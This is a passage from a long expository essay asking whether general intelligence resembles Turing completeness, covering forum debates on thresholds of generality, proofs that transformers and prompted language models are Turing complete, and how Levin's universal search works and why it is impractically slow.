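Ruthenis's best attempt uses tic-tac-toe as an example. Suppose you forget everything about the game, learn the rules again and have an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. He expects you to win easily. The rules themselves suggest good moves, so you would not start by imagining random games. The centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two, so the centre is a promising place to begin. An animal that meets a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to find out whether it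 is good. Ruthenis thinks working out a strategy from a problem's structure, without practice, requires the general planner.

Yet exhaustive search would find the best moves in chess, or in any other finite two-player game, if it ever finished. The nine squares of tic-tac-toe can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so an ordinary computer soon finds the best moves without practice. Given the rules of chess, the same program would never finish searching for its first move. Accepting every model may be a yes-or-no property of a planner, but finding good plans in time is a matter of degree. cfoster0 similarly argued that practical approximations to AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its surroundings, had not improved AI as much as other changes had.

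cfoster0 also asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis answered that octopuses, for example, would often succeed by methods that no human could ever understand, and that much of the universe would be beyond comprehension. This is a better test than it may seem. LeCun's worry was that people don't notice the problems they cannot imagine, but they would notice an octopus that kept succeeding for no reason they could find.

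But both sides expect humans to understand octopuses and octopuses not to understand humans, though for different reasons. According to cfoster0, most of nature was incomprehensible to early humans, just as it was to other species, and became comprehensible as language let people combine their discoveries over many generations. This process would have been continuous and used learning abilities that many animals share. Ruthenis thought that language and culture could not exist without the general planner.

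There can also be a sharp threshold with plenty below it. One reader of Ruthenis's post, who found it strange to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, suggested comparing intelligence to the sum of a geometric series:

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … = a / (1 − r).

The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, it grows without limit. If each useful idea in a mind led, on average, to r further ideas, a mind with r at 0.9 would eventually get ten ideas from every one it started with, and a mind with r at 1 would never run out. The threshold is exact, but minds just below it would be far more productive than minds well below it, and the same increase in r would add more ideas the closer r was to 1. No one has shown that intelligence works like this. But the series shows that there can be large differences below a sharp threshold, so even a real threshold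 would not establish that every system short of AGI is fundamentally lesser.

### The low threshold

Very simple systems can be Turing complete. cfoster0 pointed to computers with only one instruction and to Rule 110, a rule for updating a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell turns black unless it and its two neighbours are all black, all white, or black only on the left. Eight bits specify this rule, and with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation.

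If the threshold for minds is as low as the one for computers, neural networks may have passed it long ago, which would weaken the case for expecting a sudden jump in AI ability. cfoster0 asked what would follow if simple recurrent networks, which feed their results back in as new input, had already passed it in 1995. In that case, something other than the threshold separates those networks from later systems, and developers can keep learning from each system they build.

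Ruthenis denied that they had passed it. If such small networks could learn an efficient, general method for solving problems, he argued, programmers would have discovered it by hand and would be using it for everything from sorting lists to recognising images. He thinks the general planner is simple in outline but useful only when combined with a complicated model of the world and many rules of thumb. This view is plausible, but it abandons the part of the analogy that implied a low threshold for generality, since a machine can be Turing complete without a large stock of programs.

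He also assumed that a low threshold would make competence easy to achieve, which cfoster0 disputed. A simple machine may be able to run every program and still need years of programming before it does anything useful. A reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* who agreed that AGI has a threshold similarly compared humans to programming languages that are Turing complete but very awkward to use. Humans may be only barely over the threshold, since it takes years of education to produce an aeronautical engineer.

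Universality therefore has a low threshold, but nobody has shown that competence does. Ruthenis cannot easily claim both that the threshold for generality is as low as Turing completeness and that a great jump is still to come. If Rule 110 meets the threshold, a chimpanzee's brain probably does too, and perhaps an ant's. A threshold that only humans meet must be for something other than Turing completeness.

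### Running a program and finding one

A universal machine can run any program it is given, but intelligence requires finding the program. A hospital's computer can run software that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, but its ability to run any program did not help anyone write that software.

Finding a program by exhaustive search can be far harder than running it. A program of 100 bits is about as long as thirteen typed characters, much shorter than most useful programs, and may run in a fraction of a second. But there are 2^100 strings of that length, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

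It is easy to write a program that, given unlimited time and memory, would eventually find a Turing machine that computes any computable pattern in its data. The program generates a Turing machine at random, tests it on the data for a limited time, keeps it if it does better than every earlier one, and repeats, slowly raising the time limit. This method is as universal as any method of learning could be, but it is useless in practice because it would almost never find anything worth having within the lifetime of the universe.

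Shapira's comparison depends on treating a goal like a program. A program for making tea spells out every action for the machine to execute. The goal "a cup of tea on this table" describes only the result, so the AI has to work out the actions itself. A goal-complete AI therefore has to do nearly everything that people mean by intelligence, while a universal machine can be quite mechanical.

The argument depends mostly on the word "effectively". Razied, a commenter on the essay, imagined an AI that tries random actions until it reaches its goal. This AI accepts any goal and will eventually reach it, as long as no mistake is permanent. Razied concluded that the interesting part of goal-completeness is the effectiveness, not the ability to accept arbitrary goals.

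Shapira agreed that an AI which steers very slowly or weakly is a degenerate case. He replied that one could be equally pedantic about Turing completeness and ask whether a machine that lists every possible output counts as universal. It doesn't, because although it eventually prints the right answer, it never stops there and so never indicates which output is the answer. The exact definition of a universal machine excludes it without mentioning speed. The analogy fails because Shapira can't exclude an AI that acts at random without saying how effective an AI must be, at which goals and with what resources. Majumdar made much the same choices when he defined AGI.

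Earlier in the same exchange, Razied had used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system is better than any other at achieving arbitrary goals. Shapira reasonably replied that most Turing machines would print strings far too long and disordered for any computer on Earth, and that nobody thinks less of computers for that. In both cases, people care about only a small part of what is mathematically possible.

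His other defence was that the term refers to a real cluster. Humans and natural selection can steer the world towards a wide range of outcomes, while other animals and narrow AI programs cannot. He expected AI to be able to do so within a few years. The term can be useful without a sharp boundary, just as "mountain" is useful although no one can say exactly how high a hill has to be to count as one.

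The cluster is loose, however. Natural selection does not accept goals; it produces whatever reproduces. Shapira called humans goal-complete because many people "in the smartest quartile" can make plans that do much better than chance over a very broad range of goals. By that standard, some humans may not be goal-complete. The gap between humans and other animals would also look smaller if earlier human species were still alive. Such a cluster gives researchers something to aim at, but it lacks the exactness that made Turing completeness attractive as a model.

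Ruthenis himself relied on the difference between what is possible in principle and what is practical when he wrote about language models. If a user tells a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, the model answers 2. He suggested that it does this by fitting the new word into a procedure it already has for arithmetic, and that it does everything else with similar procedures at higher levels of abstraction. He accepted that enough of these procedures would, in the limit, amount to full general intelligence, but thought this could be an extremely inefficient way to get there.

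That may have been a fair criticism of the models of 2023. But he judges language models by what they can do with reasonable resources, and humans by what they could do with unlimited paper. With reasonable resources, both are general to some degree. If memory is unlimited, many systems are universal, and determining whether language models are among them requires proofs about their design.

### One design replacing many

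Shapira's history of electronics is broadly right, although the convergence was never complete. Bitcoin miners use chips that compute one function and almost nothing else, and most AI systems run on chips designed for the arithmetic neural networks need. Designers return to special circuits when one task is valuable enough and the savings are large.

A computer engineer who commented on Shapira's post argued that programmable chips took over because their components are cheap and extremely reliable, so the unnecessary steps they perform do no harm. This explanation for the convergence has little to do with universality. The engineer wrote that AI systems were unreliable, and that product designers would keep them away from anything dangerous or surround them with safeguards. For example, the controller in a tankless water heater had a thermal fuse as a backup in case it left the heating element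 on. The engineer had also often used a simple controller when a five-dollar computer running a full operating system would have worked.

Shapira replied that a programmable chip gets its reliability from the same electronic parts as a special-purpose circuit, and that software can make a system more reliable by checking and correcting itself. He expected a goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as a narrow one. He is largely right about chips, but their history can't confirm his forecast about AI, because a chip can run a program correctly without having to determine what the program should be.

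Another problem with using this history as evidence that general intelligence is one thing is that only the hardware converged, not the skills. A toothbrush and a lunar lander can contain the same kind of chip, but they do different things because they run different programs. Similarly, AI developers could settle on one architecture and still have to supply each skill separately.

Developers have nevertheless moved some way towards what Shapira predicted. One language model can translate, summarise and write computer code, which used to take three different programs, and users select the task by describing it. Of the four claims, convergence on one design has the most support, but that support comes from the cost of building systems and from how much training for one task helps with others, neither of which Turing completeness determines.

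### No higher kind of mind

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan extended the analogy to beings more advanced than humans in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He said his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspected that minds are similar. Beings with a billion years of history could think faster than people and know far more, but they would use the same basic tools. With enough patience and "a very large notebook", humans could understand whatever they had to say.

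The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger version in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that better hardware could give another being only more speed and memory, which people can also gain by using computers and other tools. Deutsch thinks a universal computer would need the right program to be a universal explainer, and that nobody yet understood creativity well enough to write it. Universality in computing is therefore only part of his case, which also needs a separate argument that people already have such a program.

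One reader of *Interview with Greg Egan*, who signed as D, objected that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka ran on the same hardware, yet Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, enough to be expected to take about ten of every eleven points between them. Another, wsinda, observed that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so the argument would imply that they could in theory understand people. Egan can reply that he meant only beings that have mastered abstract reasoning. But he then has to explain why this is the last important step, and he can't derive that from the theory of computation.

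Harald Striepe, in the same discussion, argued that understanding a complex relationship requires holding enough of it in mind at once. If so, a notebook may not be enough. Suppose an alien's brain performs 10^15 simple operations a second and a person with a pencil performs one. The person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the alien's thought, and even then might understand none of it. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, someone who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. The person doesn't understand Chinese, even if the person and the rules together do.

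Egan presumably meant more than simulating an alien's brain in a notebook. People can learn relativity from a textbook, without simulating Einstein, because his discoveries have explanations short enough to teach. Ruthenis's chunking would help in the same way. But this works only for ideas that break into manageable pieces, and neither universality nor the size of the notebook guarantees that every idea does.

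If minds are computations, the Church–Turing thesis rules out one kind of superiority, since no alien mind could calculate something that a person with unlimited time and paper could not. But it allows most of the differences that matter in practice. For example, a mind like a human one in every other respect, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds.

### A claim that needs no threshold

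Ruthenis counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, among those who expect a sudden jump, but Yudkowsky has also given an account of general intelligence that assumes much less. His encyclopaedia entry, *General intelligence*, starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They share about 95% of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large, yet humans are far better at learning an enormous variety of things. The entry uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever makes this difference. For example, bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

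This could be new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, larger brains or a mixture of many factors, and no single factor has to be all-or-nothing. Yudkowsky does not claim that humans are perfectly general. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively simpler. Some problems would defeat any general intelligence that fits in the physical universe. If someone scrambles a long random text with a secure hash function and publishes only the result, no such intelligence could recover the text by reasoning alone, though a trivial program that already contains the text can "solve" the problem. *General intelligence* therefore uses the term to mean "significantly more generally applicable" than a chimpanzee's intelligence.

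On this account, a machine could be general without reaching human level. Humans inherited special abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, and a mind without them might be weaker than a human's but still able to learn a great variety of subjects. A machine could also be more general than a human. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that rewrites part of itself into a specialised module for programming and then easily writes code without bugs. Ruthenis thought his disagreement with this was mostly about words. He argued that humans already have the complete general algorithm, but that it can't rewrite certain parts of their minds. A limit of that sort matters as much as a limit in the algorithm to anyone who wants to know what an AI can do.

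The comparison with chimpanzees has its own weakness, because much of the difference Yudkowsky describes is between chimpanzees and humans who grew up with language, schools and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. No human invented skyscrapers or space probes alone. If cfoster0 is right about culture, individual brains account for less of the gap than the list of human achievements suggests. Still, chimpanzees raised among people do not learn engineering, so something in the brain must matter, even if it mainly allows humans to learn so much from one another.

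*General intelligence* argues that if humans outperform chimpanzees at smithing, sailing and fighting with spears, without a separate instinct for each, then these activities must have some mental work in common. This bears on whether AGI is a single capability. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about brains would have seen only that ships, anvils and spears are very different. Yudkowsky suspects that people still underestimate how much different tasks share, because they notice the surface differences more easily than the shared mental work.

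Some pairs of tasks share more than others. An AI that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, and a developer would have to add something to prevent this. At the other extreme, a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe without being able to do anything else. Go turned out to be closer to tic-tac-toe than some people had predicted. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players, but it could plan only in terms of legal moves on the board, so its plans could not include phoning its opponent, Lee Sedol, at night to make him play worse the next day.

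## Language models as Turing-complete systems

If Turing completeness indicated general intelligence, a proof that a language model is Turing complete would show a lot about its capabilities. Researchers have published many such proofs for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, so it is possible to check whether they do.

Some writers treat the proofs as evidence of capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models have trouble keeping track of values that change, but describes a 2021 proof that transformers are Turing complete as encouraging because it suggests "no fundamental reason" why the models could not track these values correctly. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, calls the transformer "a fully capable, programmable computer". But the proofs rely on assumptions about how many steps the model takes, how much text it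 can process at once and how precisely it stores numbers.

### A single pass

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each prediction takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position gather information from earlier positions, and all positions do this in parallel. A longer input therefore adds work to each layer but doesn't add sequential steps.

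This is a handicap when each step of a task depends on the one before. Suppose someone lines up five cups, swaps pairs of them many times and asks for the final order. A person can follow the swaps one by one, but a model that answers immediately can take only as many steps as it has layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives reordering five objects as an example of a problem widely believed to lie outside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. A model with enough layers could still handle twenty swaps, because the limit is on solving the problem for lists of every length.

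### What reasoning steps add

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can use it as a note. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of these tokens. The limits in the first two rows of the table depend on standard conjectures about which problems are hard.

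| Reasoning tokens for an input of n tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot follow every machine that has a fixed number of states |
| About log n | 10 | Little more; still cannot always tell whether one-way streets connect two places |
| About n | 1,000 | Can follow any machine with a fixed number of states |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

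The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. For example, when the transformer simulates the machine that swaps 0s and 1s on the input 011, its first two tokens both record a move to the right. The transformer adds up these moves to find that the head is on the third cell, then looks for the latest token that records a write to that cell. There is none, so it reads the third digit of the input, a 1, and writes a token for replacing it with a 0 and moving right. The transformer never stores the tape, because it can reconstruct any cell from the input and the earlier tokens.

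Merrill and Sabharwal assume that every token can attend to all earlier ones, however many there are, and that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would roughly double the number of bits. They also slightly modify the standard transformer design and use an idealised form of attention, which is divided equally among the best matches and ignores the rest. Their results on what transformers can do show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

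### Removing the limit on steps

A transformer with a fixed limit on its steps cannot be Turing complete. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that transformers are Turing complete if they can take unlimited steps, access everything they have written and calculate with exact fractions of any length. In the proof, attention selects only the best matches, and every token carries a number that encodes its position.

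Pérez and colleagues needed unlimited precision mainly for those position numbers. Sixteen bits, for example, allow only 65,536 different codes, so a transformer must eventually give two positions the same code. They concluded that their transformer is not Turing complete at any fixed precision.

Later proofs need much less precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits for the attention weights grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For a billion billion steps, that double logarithm is only about 6.

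In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) kept both the precision and the number of parameters fixed. Only the context window, the text the model can process at once, has to grow, and it needs to be about as long as the tape the computation uses. The window works like a queue: the transformer reads the oldest token, writes a new one at the end and drops the oldest. One such transformer can compute anything computable, given the description of a Turing machine in its prompt.

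The simulation is slow because the number of tokens grows with the number of steps times the number of tape cells. A million steps on a thousand cells would take roughly a billion tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* reduces the number of tokens per step from roughly s, for a tape of s cells, to roughly s^c, where c can be as small as desired if the network is large enough. With c = 0.1 and a thousand cells, s^c is about 2.

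*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) seems to contradict Li and Wang, because it proves that no fixed-precision transformer is Turing complete. The proof relies partly on rounding, which makes a common type of position code repeat over long inputs. Li and Wang avoid this problem by adjusting the position codes whenever they lengthen the window.

### One model or a family of models

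Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these proofs describe a family of models rather than a single model. A model in actual use has a fixed context window and fixed precision. If a proof requires a longer window or finer precision for longer inputs, it uses a different model for each input length and doesn't show that any one model can handle inputs of every length. In their survey, every proof of this kind lets the window grow, and only two keep the precision constant.

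The objection is stronger against growing precision than against a growing window. Lengthening the window is like adding memory to a laptop without replacing its processor. In Li and Wang's transformer, for example, a longer window changes only the position codes. Still, the windows of deployed models do not grow with their input, so the result does not apply directly to them.

### Prompting an existing model

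Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoided this objection by using an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A model that reads only a limited amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans therefore added an external memory and a simple program that copied stored values into the prompts and saved the model's answers.

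The combined system simulates U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. Each state has its own prompt, which specifies for each symbol what to write, which way to move and which prompt comes next. One state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are 29 cases. Schuurmans turned off the randomness in the model's output, ran all 29 and found every answer correct. Since the model never receives any other prompt during the simulation, these 29 checks cover computations of any length.

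The model only evaluates one short "if" statement at a time, and a table with 29 entries could replace it. Even so, Schuurmans found that some other models failed at this task, and that Flan-U-PaLM itself could not reliably handle statements that included an "else".

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the separate memory with a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 that operates on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the matching rule, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. They translated the universal Turing machine U₁₅,₂ into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, put all the rules in a prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001 and checked the model's response to each rule. Only 16 of the rules add two symbols, but without them the string could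 never grow and the system would not be universal.

This simulation is also extremely slow. If the string has n symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the right takes at least n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model. For a hundred symbols, that is 980,400 calls, or more than eleven days at one call per second.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the demonstration on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights are public, with a smaller set of 1,857 rules. They then tried small, untrained networks with random weights. Such networks cannot follow written instructions, so they trained a codebook that translates each symbol of the Lag system into an input for the network and translates the output back. They tested three network designs with 30 random initialisations. Once the networks' internal vectors had 64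 numbers, training produced a codebook in every run that made the untrained network apply all 1,857 rules correctly.

The codebook is a nontrivial addition because it was trained specifically for these rules. But it encodes one symbol at a time, so the random network still has to combine the two symbols that determine the next output.

### Why Turing completeness does not rank models

An untrained network and a leading language model can both be Turing complete, and so can a much simpler model. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a 4-gram model, which is essentially a table for choosing the next symbol from the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine if it can add two symbols at a time.

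A strong model can also fail to meet it. Cui and colleagues kept a model's context window and precision fixed and compared ways of handling text too long for the window.

| What the system does with long text | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary | At most a finite automaton |
| Reads from the front and adds one token to the end | A Turing machine with a tape about as long as the input |
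| Reads from the front and adds one or two tokens | Turing complete |
| Reads and writes an external memory | Turing complete |

A system that relies only on summaries cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical, however good its model is. By this measure it ranks below the 4-gram table. By contrast, Cui and colleagues point out that a system able to run Python programs is Turing complete whatever model it contains. Turing completeness therefore depends more on the software around a model than on the model itself.

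Lewandowski and colleagues agree that training does not make a model universal. They argue that it improves "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, and that a model's failures are in principle failures of prompting. A suitable prompt does exist for any computable task, but someone has to find it, and Turing completeness does not measure how difficult that is. To make an untrained network play chess, a programmer would have to write a chess program and translate it into the network's codes, while a trained model may need only the request.

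### What the proofs do establish

The proofs show that nothing in the transformer's design prevents a language model with unlimited external memory from taking part in any computation that a Turing machine can perform. If such a system fails at a computable task, the cause must be its weights, its prompt, how it uses its memory, or its limits on time and memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* is therefore right that there is no fundamental barrier to keeping track of values, though a particular trained model may still do it badly.

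The results about limited resources are more informative because they give a reason to expect that a model will follow the five cups better if it can write down each swap, and they indicate roughly how many tokens it needs. Cui and colleagues likewise call for claims that specify a resource budget and what a model can learn, since a proof that a solution exists does not show that training will find it.

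Li and Wang suggest that a fixed transformer could simulate Levin's universal search, which looks for a program to solve each task so that no one has to supply it. They describe this as a form of general reasoning ability in principle. Achille and Soatto (2025) warn in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that a system with unlimited computing power and a way to check its answers could solve tasks by brute force without learning anything it could use elsewhere. How strongly universal search counts as evidence of intelligence therefore depends on how long the search takes.

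## How universal search works

Universal search solves a problem by running every possible program, giving shorter ones more time, and stopping when one produces a correct solution. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin announced that this method takes at most a constant factor longer than any solver for the problem, including solvers nobody has discovered. The constant depends on the solver and can be enormous.

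### Problems whose solutions are easy to check

Universal search requires a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, considered problems in which one is given x and must find a y that makes A(x, y) true. The verifier tests A(x, y). Neither its running time nor the length of y may grow faster than some fixed power of the length of x.

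In a factoring problem, x might be 8,051 and y a number that divides it. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding a factor by trying 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn takes 23 divisions. The gap between checking and searching widens quickly as the numbers grow. In *Fundamentals of Computing*, Levin (2020) wrote that centuries of work had produced no fast method for factoring large numbers. Similarly, checking a filled sudoku grid takes 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, but if 50 cells start empty, there are about 5 × 10^47 ways to fill them.

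Mathematics has many other cases. We can check a proposed solution of x + sin x = 3 by putting the number into the equation, an integral by differentiating it, and a formal proof by making sure that every step follows the rules. A machine can check even very long proofs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof produced with Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

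The idea that a verifier makes a problem well defined dates from the start of AI research. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote in the 1950s paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* that an intellectual problem is well defined if a test can confirm any correct solution in a finite number of steps.

### How Levin came to publish the theorem

Levin was a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, who had used universal machines to define the complexity of an object. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin recalls noticing that the same idea yields a fastest algorithm, up to a constant factor, for any search problem. He first stated it for a puzzle now called Tiling, in which a player fills a square with tiles whose edges must match. Any other search problem can be translated into Tiling, so a best method for Tiling would work for all of them.

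Kolmogorov thought the optimal algorithm was too abstract and straightforward to publish. He was much more interested in the translations, but Levin did not think those were worth publishing until he could extend them to better-known problems. Then Levin got into trouble with the Soviet authorities and feared a ban on his work. He and Kolmogorov agreed to put both results in a single paper, which the journal received on 7 June 1972. In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, Levin suggested that his trouble with the authorities led to the publication.

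The paper is two pages long, and its fame comes from the translations, which Stephen Cook and Richard Karp also developed independently in North America. The theorem on optimal search takes up one sentence, without a proof or a description of the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, recalls that even he and his colleagues in Novosibirsk, who had heard Levin lecture on the new results, never knew what the algorithm was.

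Ray Solomonoff brought the method into AI. He had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave the field its name (Grace Solomonoff, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, 2026) and had invented a theory of prediction based on short programs. In January 1979 he worked out a plan for a "thinking machine" that would use Levin's search to find its own methods. In his notes, *LevinSearch79*, he called the system "what I've been looking for for many years!"

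### Sharing time among all programs

Universal search has to divide its time among many programs. If it ran each program to completion before starting the next, it would never get past the first one that doesn't stop, and no procedure can identify all such programs in advance.

Giving every program an equal share of time is wasteful. Chen and Flum's *On Optimal Inverters* describes a schedule that starts one new program in each round and runs every program already started for one more step. A solver near the top of the list that needs a million steps will finish after about a million rounds. By then the search has taken roughly half a trillion steps, because it has started a million programs. A solver that needs ten times as many steps makes the search a hundred times longer.

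Universal search avoids this by giving each program a fixed share of the total time, and a smaller share to longer programs. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) describes a version called SEARCH, which works in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program p whose length l(p) is less than i bits.
2. Run p on the problem for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, counting the time needed to check its output.
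3. If an output passes the verifier, print it and stop.
4. If none does, start phase i + 1 and run everything again from the beginning, with twice as much time for each program.

Suppose a reference machine has only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. Program 0 runs forever, 10 and 111 print wrong answers, and 110 finds a correct answer in 7 steps, including the check.

| Phase | Steps for 0 | Steps for 10 | Steps for 110 | Steps for 111 | Most steps in phase |
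|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | – | – | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

Program 110 runs out of time in phases 4 and 5 and succeeds in phase 6, so the whole search takes at most 120 steps. Program 0 uses all its allotted steps in every phase, but it can't block the others. The verifier rejects the wrong answers. Nobody has to know which program is the solver or prove that it always works.

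Solomonoff's mid-1980s paper *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason for dividing the time this way. A gambler can make several bets, each at most once, and all have the same prize. To spend as little as possible on average before winning, the gambler should start with the bet that has the highest chance of winning per dollar. If one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, and another costs $1 and wins a tenth of the time, starting with the $10 bet costs $10.50 on average, while starting with the $1 bet costs $10. In universal search, programs take the place of bets, and running time takes the place of money. If a program of length l has a chance of about 2^(−l) of being a solver, the search tries programs in roughly the best order. Levin's theorem does not depend on that assumption and holds even if the only solvers are long.

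### Why the bound holds

None of the four programs above is the beginning of another. A set of programs with this property is called prefix-free. A machine can enforce the property by reading its program one bit at a time, without reading past the end. The property limits how long a phase can take.

Flip a coin repeatedly and write down 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The chance that the sequence begins with a particular program p is 2^(−l(p)). A sequence can't begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The chances therefore belong to events that exclude each other, and they add up to at most 1:

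∑ 2^(−l(p)) ≤ 1.

Phase i gives each program p of length l(p) 2^i × 2^(−l(p)) steps. By the Kraft inequality, all the programs together get at most 2^i steps, apart from the bookkeeping needed to switch between them. If every string of bits were a program, there would be 2^l programs of length l, and the programs of each length would use the full 2^i steps on their own, so phase 30 would take 29 times as long.

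Now take any solver p, and let T be the number of steps it needs to find a solution and have it checked. It succeeds in the first phase i for which

2^(i − l(p)) ≥ T.

The allowance doubles from one phase to the next, so in that phase it is less than 2T, and 2^i is less than 2 × 2^(l(p)) × T. All the phases up to that point take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than twice 2^i. Hence

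total time < 4 × 2^(l(p)) × T.

Solomonoff's paper gives the factor as 2 instead of 4. That is correct if the last phase gives the solver exactly the time it needs, but in the worst case the last phase allows almost twice as much.

The proof uses only the fact that p solves the problem, so the bound applies to every solver at once. If one solver is short and slow and another is long and fast, the search takes no longer than the smaller of the two bounds.

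The constant also depends on how efficiently a machine can run other programs. Levin stated his theorem for a type of machine that Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky had designed, whose memory is a network of linked cells. A single-tape Turing machine would lose more time moving back and forth between programs.

### A simpler schedule

Hutter also describes a version called SIMPLE, from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. It puts all programs in a list and runs them one step at a time in this order:

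1213121412131215…

The first program gets every second step. The second gets every second step of those that remain, the third gets every second step of those that still remain, and so on. Program number k therefore runs once every 2^k steps. If it needs T steps, including the check, the search finishes within

2^k × T + 2^(k−1)

steps. The third program, for instance, runs at steps 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36, so if it needs five steps, the search ends at step 36 at the latest.

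SIMPLE is easy to understand and never starts a program over, but its slowdown depends on k, the solver's place in the list, rather than on the solver's length. In a list that starts with the shortest programs, a 20-bit solver could be around number one million. SIMPLE would then be slower than the solver by a factor of about 2^1,000,000, compared with at most 2^22 for SEARCH.

Even so, Hutter points out that SIMPLE is only a constant factor slower than SEARCH. SEARCH is a program, so it has a number in the list, and SIMPLE gives it a fixed share of the steps. Two algorithms can be equivalent "up to a constant factor" even if one finishes in seconds and the other would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

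### How long the search takes

On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a solver p that needs 1,000 steps, including the check, would finish in a millionth of a second if run on its own. Since 2^10 is 1,024, universal search reaches the solution in phase l(p) + 10, after at most 2^(l(p) + 11) steps.

| Length of the solver | Steps at most | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
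| 10 bits | 2 million | 2 thousandths of a second |
| 20 bits | 2 billion | 2 seconds |
| 30 bits | 2 trillion | 37 minutes |
| 40 bits | 2 × 10^15 | 26 days |
| 60 bits | 2 × 10^21 | 75,000 years |
| 80 bits | 2 × 10^27 | 78 billion years |
| 200 bits | 3 × 10^63 | 10^47 years |

Every extra bit in the solver's length doubles the search time, so the method is impractical for all but the shortest solvers. Even a 200-bit solver, which is only about 25 typed characters, is too long. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, warns that the search may be extremely slow even when the solver is only about 10 bytes (80 bits) long.

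A faster computer helps very little. A computer a thousand times faster could search for solvers only ten bits longer in the same time, or a little more than one typed character.

The reference machine matters more. If a solver takes 60 bits to write in one programming language and 30 in another, the search runs about a billion times faster in the second. Levin said in his 2021 talk that a good search would therefore need a language that wastes almost no bits. He suspected that human brains have something like this, because they evolved for jumping in trees and yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. That suggested to him that people have "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms" built in.

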